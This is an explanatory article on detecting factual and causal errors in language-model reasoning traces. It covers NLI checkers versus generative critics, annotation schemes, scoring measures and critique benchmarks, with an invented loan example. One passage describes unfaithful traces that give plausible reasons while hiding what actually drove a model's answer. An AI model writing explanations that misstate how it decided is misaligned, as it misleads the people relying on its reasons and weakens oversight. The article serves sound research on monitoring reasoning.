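# Detecting factual and causal errors in model-generated reasoning, and natural language inference as a judge

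## What does it mean for one model to check another's reasoning?

A language model that answers a question usually also gives reasons for its answer. Together, these reasons form its reasoning trace, which can contain mistakes even when the answer is right. People cannot read every trace, so researchers have built automatic checkers, in which a second model reads the trace and marks statements that are factually wrong or do not support the conclusion.

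An invented loan decision shows the task in small. A bank gives a language model this profile and asks whether the applicant has good or bad credit:

> The applicant is 41 years old and has worked for the same employer for nine years. She has almost no savings and fell behind on two earlier loans. She wants to borrow 5,000 euros over two years.

The model answers "good credit" and gives three reasoning points, a reasoning point being one sentence that offers a reason for the conclusion:

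1. She has worked for the same employer for nine years, which points to a steady income.
2. She has large savings to fall back on.
3. She fell behind on the repayments of two earlier loans, which makes her a dependable borrower.

Point 1 is sound. Point 2 is a factual error because it misstates the profile. Point 3 reports the profile accurately but counts a bad record in the applicant's favour. In *Natural Language Inference as a Judge*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues call this a causal error, meaning that the reason does not support the verdict. The term has little to do with causes and effects in the world.

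### Why the verdict is not enough

If the applicant repays the loan, a test that compares the verdict with the outcome will mark the model correct without checking points 2 and 3. Wu and colleagues see two dangers in this. A loan officer may take the points as a justification and repeat them, and a bad trace behind a correct verdict suggests that the model reached it by luck. Checking the reasoning is also faster, because anyone can compare point 2 with the profile today, two years before it is known whether the verdict was right.

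Models do produce reasons like point 3 in practice. Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025), in *Exploring the Reliability of Self-explanation and its Relationship with Classification*, gave three small language models a cleaned-up version of the German credit dataset, a public set of loan applicants, and read the explanations for 100 cases, half positive and half negative. Depending on the model and the kind of case, 16 to 32 percent of explanations contained at least one factual error, and 52 to 82 percent contained causal errors. The models had two to four billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about large current systems. The problem also occurs outside credit. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics on which 51.8 percent of right answers came with invalid reasoning.

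### Correct reasoning and faithful reasoning

A separate question is whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that gives a correct causal abstraction of the model's underlying computation. The explanation may simplify, but the reasons it gives must be the ones that produced the answer.

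A trace can have either property without the other. If the applicant's age settled the verdict and the model then wrote three true and relevant sentences about her job, every sentence would pass a check for errors, but the trace would still hide the real reason for the decision. If the model did treat missed repayments as a good sign, point 3 would be a terrible reason but an accurate record of how the model decided. It would count as faithful under the judging instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), since it represents a flawed but genuine line of reasoning.

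A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a model reasoned step by step or wrote the chain afterward to fit an answer it already had. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this point with synthetic tasks, where even a perfectly consistent chain may have been produced either way. The paper's stricter test replaces an intermediate step with a different one and checks whether the final answer follows the replacement or still depends on the original input. Faithfulness also does not seem to track correctness in practice. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared measures of unfaithfulness with whether the final answer was right and found no consistently clear association across datasets and models.

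Detecting factual and causal errors means checking whether the reasoning is correct. This requires the profile and the trace, but not access to the model's internals. The term "faithfulness" can mislead here because, as Lee and Hockenmaier point out, it most often means that a text agrees with its input and with its own earlier steps. A paper with "faithfulness" in its title may well be about errors like point 2.

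### Two kinds of checker

The obvious way to check a trace is to ask another language model what is wrong with it. A model used this way is called a critic. It is generative, meaning that it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Lee and Hockenmaier list several tasks a critic can be given: judging the whole trace, finding the first faulty step, or judging a single step given the ones before it. A good critique of the loan trace would point out that the profile rules out large savings and that missed repayments count against the applicant. Critics are flexible and can explain their judgments, but Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, list high cost, poor reproducibility, a preference for the judge's own output, and the risk of hallucination by the judge as drawbacks.

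The alternative is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. This is usually an encoder, a relatively small model that processes both texts together and outputs a probability for each of the three labels instead of generating text. The encoder in Oukelmoun and colleagues' system has 435 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the generative models used alongside it. It fits in less than a gigabyte of memory and needs only one pass for each pair of texts, whereas a generative judge has to process the whole source document and then write out its reasoning.

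The encoder does not explain its judgment, and someone must decide in advance which two texts it compares. It is also sometimes used with a generative model. Oukelmoun and colleagues call one once per response to split the response into separate claims. Their system beat the alternatives on three of four benchmarks, but all the generative models in the comparison were small and compressed, and they do not claim that it beats the strongest judges.

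The two approaches overlap, since a generative model can also do NLI if you ask it whether the first text implies the second. Wu and colleagues test both kinds of model this way.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

In natural language inference (NLI), the premise is the text taken as given, and the hypothesis is the text tested against it. Here, the loan profile is the premise.

- Entailment: the hypothesis follows from the premise. The profile entails "The applicant has a job."
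- Contradiction: the hypothesis is false if the premise is true. The profile contradicts "The applicant has large savings."
- Neutral: the premise does not settle the matter. The profile leaves open "The applicant owns her home."

Entailment does not necessarily run both ways. Nine years with one employer entails having a job, but the reverse does not hold.

"Follows" has also always had a looser meaning here than in logic. PASCAL, a European research network, ran the first challenge on what researchers then called textual entailment. Under the definition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text and ordinary background knowledge. The inference can be very probable rather than certain. For example, one text described a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the annotators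 accepted that he "died in 1993", although he could in theory have died of his wounds the following year. A checker that uses this standard will accept reasonable inferences, which is mostly what one wants when judging whether a steady job suggests a steady income.

### From textual entailment to checking summaries

The 2005 challenge was meant to capture a task that many applications share. A question-answering system must find a text that entails the answer, and a summariser should drop a sentence that the others already entail. The test set had 800 pairs of texts, and in half of them the first text entailed the second, so guessing would get 50 percent right. Most systems got between 50 and 60 percent, and a simple program that only measured word overlap got 57.

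At first the answer was either yes or no. The third challenge had an optional task with three answers, and Voorhees reports in *Contradictions and Justifications* that contradictions made up only about 10 percent of the cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included the three-way decision in the next round. NIST's *TAC 2008 Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) Track* (2008) gives the aim as pushing systems towards finer distinctions, so that they distinguish a claim the text doesn't address from one it rules out. The bank would make a phone call to check "She owns her home", which the text doesn't address, but would correct "She has large savings", which the text contradicts.

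The field lacked data until Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, of 570,152 sentence pairs in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Workers saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the new captions might describe animals outdoors (entailment), puppies chasing a stick (neutral) and pets sitting on a couch (contradiction).

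The statements "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they describe the same boat. Tying both sentences to one photo made that assumption safe in most cases. Loan files also have a single subject, since the profile and reasoning points all concern one applicant. When Bowman and colleagues had annotators recheck some of the pairs, all five chose the same label for only 58 percent of them, and agreement was weakest on the neutral label.

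Captions use a narrow range of English, with little about time, belief or what ought to happen. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced MultiNLI, or MNLI, which contains another 433,000 pairs from ten genres, ranging from telephone calls to government reports. A type of model that scored 86.7 percent on SNLI scored about 72 percent on MultiNLI, although human agreement was about the same on both.

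Once models could judge entailment well, researchers tried them on machine-written summaries. They used the source document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and a summary not entailed by the document presumably contained an error. Early results were poor. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) found that off-the-shelf entailment models were not good enough, and another group measured 52 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no decision.

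Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, traced the failure to the length of the texts, since the models had been trained on pairs of sentences but were given whole documents. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. Laban and colleagues paired every summary sentence with every document sentence and kept the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence. The first two sentences scored 0.98 and 0.99, and the unsupported one scored 0.04. A refined version of the method reached a balanced accuracy (defined below) of 74.4 percent over six datasets, compared with 69.4 percent for the best earlier method without NLI.

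The same method can be applied to the loan trace with little change. The profile replaces the document, and a reasoning point replaces the summary sentence. This should be enough to catch point 2. Point 3 describes the applicant's record accurately, so it must also be compared with the verdict.

### How to score a checker

Take 100 statements, 10 of which contain an error, and a checker that flags 12 of them:

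| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 statements with an error | 8 | 2 |
| 90 correct statements | 4 | 86 |

Plain accuracy is 94 percent, only four points higher than a checker that never flags anything would get. Accuracy can be misleading in error detection because errors are usually the minority, so researchers use other measures. The 2005 test set did not have this problem because it was balanced.

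| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged statements that contain an error | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Recall | share of errors that the checker flags | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | share of correct statements that the checker flags | 4/90 = 0.04 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.73 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of correct statements that the checker leaves alone | (8/10 + 86/90)/2 = 0.88 |

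A checker that never flags anything has a recall of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Flagging everything also gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Even when the false positive rate is low, many of a checker's alarms can be false. Here the rate is only 4 percent, yet a third of the alarms are false because there are so many more correct statements than incorrect ones.

An F1 score depends on which class the checker is meant to find. The score of 0.73 is for finding errors, and the same checker scores 0.97 for finding correct statements. Balanced accuracy is the same in both cases.

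All these numbers depend on the threshold for calling a statement suspicious. Because an NLI model gives a probability, one can also rank the 100 statements from most to least suspicious and score the ranking with either of two measures.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold for flagging an error changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct statement. Random ranking gives 0.50 and perfect ranking gives 1.

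AUPRC is instead the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall. It is often computed as average precision, the mean of the precision values measured at each true case going down the ranked list. NIST's *RTE-4 Guidelines for Participants* (2008) used this measure for entailment systems. In error detection, the true cases are the errors, and a random ranking scores roughly the proportion of errors among all cases, here 0.10.

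AUROC and average precision can differ widely for the same ranking. Suppose the checker puts 10 correct statements at the top of its list, then all 10 errors, then the other 80 correct statements. Each error outranks 80 of the 90 correct statements, so AUROC is 0.89. But a reviewer working down the list meets 10 false alarms before the first error, and average precision is only 0.33.

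## What counts as a factual error or a causal error, and who decides?

Every measure of a checker compares its flags with labels that people wrote. If two groups of annotators follow different rules, the same checker can score well on one group's data and poorly on the other's. The rules do differ, even where researchers describe them in the same words.

### Four criteria for judging a step

Lee and Hockenmaier sorted the existing criteria into four groups. The criteria apply to the steps of a reasoning trace, where later steps build on earlier ones.

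- **Groundedness**: the step is true according to the query, which includes any documents the model received. If a document gives New York as the drummer Buddy Rich's birthplace and the trace has him born in Chicago, the step is ungrounded.
- **Validity**: the step contains no error. For factual questions, researchers usually take this to mean that the earlier steps entail it, or at least do not contradict it. In mathematics it means that the calculation is right.
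- **Coherence**: the earlier steps supply what the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing explains where the 42 came from.
- **Utility**: the step helps the model reach the correct answer. One can estimate this from how often the model gets there when it continues from that step.

One sentence can fail several of these four criteria. "Albert Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955. It is also invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76. Coherence is the most subjective criterion. For example, the annotators of two datasets disagreed over whether an explanation needs the step "A part of something is present in that something".

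A factual error in a loan trace is a failure of groundedness, since the profile is the source. A causal error is harder to classify. If the verdict counts as the last step, the error is a failure of validity, because "good credit" does not follow from two badly repaid loans. But Lee and Hockenmaier also discuss answers that the preceding steps do not support, and they classify those as failures of coherence.

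Utility also seems similar to causal error, but it depends on the correct answer rather than the answer the model gave. If the applicant really is a bad risk, her missed repayments are the most useful fact in the trace. Point 3 is still a causal error, because the model used those missed repayments to argue for good credit.

The division into two error types predates the survey. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) judged explanations by whether they agreed with the input (factuality) and whether they entailed the answer (consistency). When one model explained before answering questions that required combining two paragraphs, 91 percent of its explanations were consistent and 80 percent were factual. Yuan and colleagues cite Ye and Durrett for the idea of a logically inconsistent explanation.

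In the credit data the balance is reversed, and causal errors are more than four times as common as factual ones. One likely reason is that a loan profile is short, so there are few facts to misstate. But it mixes good signs with bad ones, and the model has to judge which are which.

### Four meanings of "causal"

The word "causal" has at least four meanings in this literature. These invented sentences about the loan applicant illustrate them:

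| What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The reason points the wrong way for the verdict | "She fell behind on two loans, which makes her dependable." |
| The step does not follow from earlier steps | "She is 41 and has been with her employer for nine years, so she joined at 35." |
| The source does not support a claim about cause and effect in the world | "She fell behind because she had lost her job." |
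| The text did not cause the model's answer | "She has a steady job", when the model actually decided on her age |

For Wu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues, a causal error is a reason that supports the wrong verdict. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) use "causality" for whether each step follows logically from the steps before it. They take correct mathematical solutions and have a language model rewrite one step so that it no longer follows, for instance by flipping a comparison, swapping a quantity or misapplying a rule. They call the rewritten step "acausal". A reader can find the fault from that step and the ones before it, without considering a verdict. They pair causality with coverage, which is whether the essential intermediate inferences are present and so resembles coherence.

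A checker treats claims about cause and effect as matters of fact, although most people would expect "causal" to refer to such claims. In an example from *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, by Cattan, Roit and colleagues, a news article reported that a man with measles had died and that tests had not yet established the cause. A machine-written summary called him "a man who died of measles". The article does not support this, so it is a factual error, just as inventing a reason for the applicant's missed repayments would be.

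Faithfulness is about whether the text caused the answer. Tests that alter a step to see whether the answer changes accordingly can also be used for other purposes. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues perturb steps to find out whether one step depends on another, and they call their framework "causality-inspired".

The written reasons in the credit data could not have caused the verdicts in this way, because each response gives the verdict first and a model writes from left to right. Ye and Durrett make the same point about any prompt that puts the answer first.

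Below, "causal error" means either a reason that points the wrong way or a step that does not follow. In the credit data, it always means a reason that points the wrong way.

### How the credit traces got their labels

The profiles come from the German credit dataset. Yuan and colleagues had already removed outdated features, including some amounts in Deutsche Marks, and replaced exact numbers with coarse percentile descriptions. Wu and colleagues gave 50 positive and 50 negative cases to three small models. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 862 reasoning points, Phi-3.5-mini 515 and Gemma-2-2B 495, for a total of 1,872.

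Two of the authors labelled every point independently:

1. They first judged factuality, and marked a factual error if the point involved non-factual information.
2. If the point passed, they judged causality. They marked a causal error if the model presented a negatively framed point as support for a positive verdict, or the reverse.
3. They then compared their labels and took the conflicts to the senior authors, who helped them reach a consensus.

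| Label | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 72 | 3.8% |
| Causal error | 329 | 17.6% |
| Neither | 1,471 | 78.6% |

(Wu and colleagues print 3.9 percent for factual errors, but 72 out of 1,872 rounds to 3.8.)

This narrow definition of a causal error covers reversed reasons but not irrelevant or weak ones. "She is 41" doesn't obviously favor either verdict, so it would pass under both. The annotators also compare the verdict only with how the sentence frames the fact, and do not check whether such applicants actually repay.

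People can disagree about whether some facts count for or against an applicant. If a loan applicant already has three loans, this may show that other lenders trust her or that she owes too much. If a model counts the loans in her favour, whether an annotator labels this a causal error depends on the annotator's view of lending.

The definition of a factual error is also unclear about claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the model writes "She owns her home" and the profile doesn't mention housing, Wu and colleagues don't say whether that counts as "non-factual information". Cattan and colleagues would count it as an error, because they put everything the source fails to support into one class, whether the source contradicts it or leaves it open. The distinction matters to a bank, which might approve a loan because of a house that the model made up.

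### The error rate depends on the unit

Yuan and colleagues published error rates for the same three models in March 2025, eight months before the paper by Wu and colleagues. Those rates, 16 to 32 percent for factual errors and 52 to 82 percent for causal errors, look far worse than 3.8 and 17.6 percent. The main difference is that Yuan and colleagues counted whole responses and marked a response as faulty if it had even one bad sentence.

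By their figures, 22 percent of the 300 responses contain a factual error and 64 percent contain a causal one. These percentages are close to what the error rates per point would produce if errors occurred independently. A response contains about six points, so if each has a 3.8 percent chance of a factual error, about 22 percent of responses will contain at least one. The same calculation, adjusted for the different lengths of the models' responses, gives about 69 percent for causal errors. That is a little above the reported 64 percent, so causal errors probably cluster somewhat in the same responses.

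Response length also distorts comparisons between models, because Llama wrote nearly nine points per response and the other two wrote about five. The table compares the reported share of responses with a causal error to the share expected if every point from every model had a 17.6 percent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Points per response | Expected share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 | 81% | 81% |
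| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.2 | 63% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 62% | 52% |

Llama has the worst record on causal errors per response, but the length of its answers would explain this. Yuan and colleagues concluded that Gemma made fewer causal errors than the other two models. Gemma did make fewer than its length would predict, but after accounting for length, its advantage over Llama is much smaller than the gap between 52 and 81. Llama's record on factual errors looks better when length is considered, because only 18 percent of its responses contained one, while their length would predict 29 percent.

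These comparisons assume that the two papers describe the same responses and labels, which is likely but not certain. Yuan, Zhang and Ma co-wrote both papers, which use the same dataset, models, split into 50 positive and 50 negative cases, and definition of a causal error. The counts are also compatible. The March rates imply 66 responses with a factual error and 193 with a causal error, and the November data has enough of each to include them (72 and 329). However, Wu and colleagues write that they constructed their own data, and they do not mention reusing the earlier labels.

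The same all-or-nothing rule applies within a sentence. *CLATTER* (2025) treats a sentence as a set of smaller facts. The source entails the sentence if it entails all of the facts, and contradicts the sentence if it contradicts at least one. Otherwise, the label is neutral. A long sentence therefore has more ways to fail than a short one, just as a long response does.

The right unit depends on the purpose. A loan officer who reads the whole response wants to know how often responses contain an error, and most of them do. Someone building a detector that scores one point at a time needs the rate per point, which shows how rare errors are and therefore how many false alarms to expect.

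### How far can one trust the credit labels?

In their abstract, Wu and colleagues attribute the annotations to "domain experts". These experts are two of the paper's authors. They work in decision science at American Express, so they may well know lending, but they are not independent, because the same team defined the errors, applied the definitions and then tested detectors against the resulting labels. The team has published the dataset, so others can check the labels.

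The paper also gives no figure for how often the two annotators agreed before they settled their conflicts, so it is hard to tell whether the definitions are clear enough for other people to apply. Even a high rate of agreement would not show that they are, because it could arise by chance. Two annotators who each flagged 4 percent of the points at random would still agree on about 92 percent of them, since both would leave nearly everything unflagged. Researchers therefore prefer statistics such as kappa and alpha, which correct for chance. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than guessing.

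Labelling mistakes matter most for the factual errors because there are only 72 of them, so each mislabelled one changes a detector's recall by more than a percentage point.

The annotators checked for factual errors first and stopped if they found one, so a point with both faults, such as "She recently went bankrupt, which shows she has experience with money," would be marked only as a factual error. The 329 causal errors are therefore a minimum. At most 72 more could be among the factual errors, so the true share is between 17.6 and 21.4 percent. This range is small, but if the 72 points stay in the causality test as points without a causal error, a detector that correctly flags a reversed reason in one of them will be marked as giving a false alarm.

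Annotators may agree more often when they judge in sequence. In *CogniBench*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had annotators label statements from dialogues in two ways. The annotators agreed 91.5 percent of the time when they chose directly among all the categories, and 96.2 percent when they worked through a fixed series of decisions. The series also needed about half as many interventions from quality control. The agreement percentages are not corrected for chance.

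But the tests in that study get progressively stricter. An annotator asks whether an inference is rational, meaning that one could reasonably believe it, then whether the source supports it, and finally whether it is unequivocal, meaning that no other reasonable interpretation exists. A statement that fails one test should also fail the stricter ones, so stopping at the first failure loses no information. Factuality and causality are not ordered this way, because a false statement can still argue for or against the verdict. An annotator who stops after the factual judgment doesn't record which it does.

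Whether a step is labeled an error also depends on which standard in the ladder is applied. Point 1 in the loan trace is the inference that the applicant has a steady income because she has spent nine years with one employer. This is rational and her profile supports it, but it isn't unequivocal, since she might work on commission and earn very different amounts each month. Tang and colleagues want systems that make high-stakes decisions, such as medical or trading systems, to meet the unequivocal standard. A bank that adopted this standard would have to flag point 1, even though the inference is sound by the looser standard of ordinary textual entailment.

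### Labelling facts and logic separately

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of double errors by making the two judgments independent. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains step-by-step answers from three language models to questions about general knowledge, sport and rough numerical estimates. The main part has 1,002 answers with 3,360 steps in total.

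Annotators first decided whether a step was relevant and whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both. In one task, they then judged the logic of each inference as if all the facts were true. In a separate task, which different people could do, annotators compared each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and labeled it fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or unsupported. A step like "She owns her home" would thus get its own label instead of being grouped with other errors.

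One of their examples is the question of whether California or Texas has more people. The answer gives California's population as 39.24 million and Texas's, wrongly, as 39.53 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The annotators would mark the Texas figure as a factual error and the conclusion as logically correct, because it follows from the two figures. Under the credit procedure, an annotator would reject the conclusion as false and stop, so the labels would not show that the inference was valid.

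Even with separate labels, there is no good way to say whether a step is right when it follows from an inference that was already wrong. Jacovi and colleagues leave the logical correctness of such steps undefined.

In the main part of REVEAL, 77.3 percent of answers contain a step that the evidence does not fully support, while 18.5 percent contain a logical error. The credit data show the opposite pattern, but much of the difference comes from the source of the evidence. The credit model had the profile when it wrote its reasons, whereas REVEAL's Wikipedia paragraphs came from a later search, which often failed to find the right ones. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps by hand and found that 19 were false. The other 21 were true, but the paragraphs were irrelevant or required further knowledge to connect them to the claim. Calling a step "unsupported" is therefore a much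 weaker sign that the step is false when the evidence comes from a search than when it is the complete loan file.

Agreement among the annotators was low. With five annotations per item, alpha was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. The researchers moved an entire answer into a separate set of borderline cases if any step had no label chosen by at least three annotators, which removed 18 percent of the answers. Annotators often disagreed about facts because it was unclear how much world knowledge they could use or where one label ended and the next began. Most disagreements about logic involved calculations, units and unclear references.

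Excluding the disputed answers makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier because it removes the cases people disagreed on. Wu and colleagues do not describe excluding any. Every conflict ended in a consensus label, so the credit data probably still contains unmarked points on which reasonable annotators would differ.

Keeping the labels separate is useful when testing checkers. Jacovi and colleagues compared several prompted language models with an 11-billion-parameter NLI model, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

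| Checker | Is the fact supported? | Does the step follow? |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |

The NLI model was the best at checking facts but the worst at checking logic. It tended to reject logical steps, while the prompted models tended to accept them. A combined label of "correct" or "incorrect" would have hidden this pattern. Lee and Hockenmaier conclude from these results that skill at judging groundedness does not carry over well to judging validity, and they doubt that ready-made NLI models are suitable for judging validity. All of these models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

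### Labelling units smaller than a sentence

A sentence-level label shows that a sentence contains an error but doesn't identify the error. The summary of the measles case contained three mistakes: it gave measles as the cause of death, it misreported what the post-mortem had failed to establish, and it said an inquest was already open when it had yet to open. A single "unsupported" label covers all three mistakes, along with the parts of the sentence that were correct.

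Cattan and colleagues therefore split each sentence into question-and-answer pairs, a method they call QASemConsistency. Each pair covers one relation between an event and something involved in it. For example, "Who died? A man" is supported, but "How someone died? From measles" is not. In their worked example, the article supports 7 of 12 pairs, while two earlier ways of splitting the same sentence leave only 1 supported unit out of 5, because those units still mix right and wrong information.

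The dataset contains 3,098 pairs from news summaries, short biographies and search engine answers, with about six pairs per sentence. For 27 percent of the events, the source supported some pairs but not others, so a single label for the whole event would not have shown which pairs were supported.

Three crowd workers judged each pair, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 depending on the type of text. Earlier benchmarks had reported 0.58 for whole sentences and 0.35 for individual words. Cattan and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the smaller unit, which gives an annotator only one thing to decide at a time. This is plausible, but they also trained their workers and gave them personal feedback, and the texts were not all the same, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unit size.

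The finer labels caught errors that earlier annotators had missed. In 10 of 74 news summaries, the new annotators found unsupported pairs even though earlier annotators had judged those 10 summaries fully supported. On inspection, 7 of the 10 contained errors, 2 could be read either way, and the new annotators were wrong about 1.

Even with small units, annotators must judge how to use background knowledge. Cattan and colleagues let them combine the source with common knowledge, as long as the support comes at least partly from the source. For example, a text reporting that boiling water spilled on Max's hand supports the statement that water hotter than 80 degrees Celsius spilled on his hand. It does not support "Water reaches its boiling point at 100 degrees Celsius", because that is common knowledge and does not depend on the text.

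The method also requires many judgments. At six pairs per sentence, the 1,872 credit points would require more than 11,000. The program that generates the pairs makes mistakes, so someone has to filter out the bad ones. Automatic judges can do only some of the work. GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 76 to 82 percent on the pairs, and the best specialised NLI model, with 770 million parameters, reached 70 to 78 percent.

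Splitting the loan trace in this way would make what Wu and colleagues call a causal error in point 3 count as a factual one. The profile supports the pairs about the applicant falling behind on two loans. But the model also wrote that this "makes her a dependable borrower", which would become a separate pair that the profile does not support. If the model had written only "She fell behind on two earlier loans" beneath a verdict of good credit, the profile would support every pair.

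## How do benchmarks ask a model to critique reasoning?

Researchers test a model's ability to critique reasoning on benchmarks, which are collections of reasoning whose errors are already known. In the easiest format, the model only has to decide whether an answer is wrong, while in the hardest it has to explain the mistake well enough to match an expert's explanation. Scores from different formats are not comparable, partly because guessing succeeds much more often in some than in others.

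This invented problem fits every format:

> A woman borrows 4,800 euros for two years. The bank adds a fixed charge of 10 percent of the loan, and she repays the total in equal monthly instalments. How much is each instalment?

A model answers in four steps:

1. The charge is 10 percent of 4,800 euros, which is 480 euros.
2. She has to repay 4,800 + 480 = 5,280 euros.
3. She makes 12 monthly payments.
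4. Each instalment is 5,280 / 12 = 440 euros.

Step 3 is wrong because two years have 24 months, so the right answer is 220 euros.

| What the critic must give | Correct response | What a guesser would score |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on the whole answer | "Incorrect" | 50% accuracy |
| A verdict on one statement, here step 3 | "The problem contradicts it" | 50% balanced accuracy |
| The first wrong step, or "no error" | "Step 3" | 20% accuracy |
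| Every faulty step | "Step 3" | F1 of 0.40 |
| A written critique | "Two years have 24 monthly payments, not 12" | Close to zero |

The figure for whole answers assumes that half of them are correct. To find the first wrong step, the guesser picks one of five responses (four steps and "no error"). To find every wrong step, it flags all four steps, which gives a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1.

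### A verdict on the whole answer

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces CriticBench, a benchmark of 3,234 answers to school mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Google's PaLM-2 models wrote all the answers, and exactly half are correct. Luo and colleagues chose wrong answers that looked convincing, such as the most frequent wrong answer to a problem or a program that passed most of its tests. Another group used the name CriticBench for a different benchmark in 2024.

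In 2023, pretrained models of medium size or smaller did about as well as random guessing at critiquing reasoning. The largest PaLM-2 model clearly beat chance on mathematics and misconceptions but reached only 54 percent on code.

The critic writes an analysis before its verdict, but only the verdict is scored. A critic could reject the loan answer because its analysis wrongly puts the charge in step 1 at 500 euros, and still get full credit. Luo and colleagues accept this because earlier work had found that correct analyses and correct final answers tend to occur together.

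Another problem is that the labels record only whether the final answer is right, so a critic that notices a bad step in a solution with a right answer is marked wrong. This hardly matters for school mathematics, where Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found faulty steps in only 3.5 percent of the solutions with right answers. On olympiad-level problems they found them in more than half, so labels like these would be close to useless there for judging a critic of the reasoning.

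### A verdict on one statement

In this format, which the credit data and REVEAL both use, the critic receives a single statement and a source text to check it against. The critic doesn't have to search for the error, but someone has to choose the source text, and that choice can reverse the label. If the source text is only the loan problem, step 4 is false, because she pays 220 euros a month. If the source text also includes step 3, step 4 follows from it.

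A checker can score well here by accepting everything, which would give an accuracy of 78.6 percent on the credit data. The same problem affects the surgery portion of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which experts judged model-written arguments sentence by sentence. Its F1 score measures how well a critic recognises correct sentences, which make up about 69 percent of the test, so a critic that accepted every sentence would score 0.81. The best model and the majority vote of three clinicians both scored 0.94.

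### The first wrong step

Localisation means naming the step that contains an error. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested it with BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 traces that PaLM 2 wrote on five tasks. The tasks are sorting words, keeping track of swapped objects, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. The critic must name the first mistaken step or report that there is none, and a response one step off counts as wrong. GPT-4 had the best result in 2023, at 52.9 percent.

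That result is out of date. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reran the benchmark with models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored between 64 and 92 percent depending on the task and averaged 84 percent. The GPT-4 scores listed for comparison average 40 percent and match those Tyen and colleagues got by showing GPT-4 the whole trace at once. Word sorting was still the hardest task for o3.

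Benchmarks of this kind stop at the first error to avoid having to decide how to label later steps that build on it, such as step 4 of the loan solution. Jacovi and colleagues faced this problem in REVEAL.

ProcessBench applies this format to harder mathematics. Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution, if there was one, with a reference solution to consult. The paper also calls its main score F1, but it is the harmonic mean of two accuracies rather than of precision and recall. The first is how often the critic finds the earliest error in a flawed solution, and the second is how often it accepts a correct one.

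In December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest with 87.9, followed by QwQ-32B-Preview with 71.5 and GPT-4o with 61.9. Process reward models, which are trained specifically to score steps, did worse, and the best one then available scored 42.1. Some of these reward models had learned from automatic labels that measure only a step's utility, and a faulty step can have high utility if models often recover from it or reach the right answer by luck. Zheng and colleagues trained their own process reward model on human labels, and it scored 56.5.

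Human labels still seem to matter. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the strongest model on ProcessBench was trained with additional large-scale supervision of individual steps, while a model trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low.

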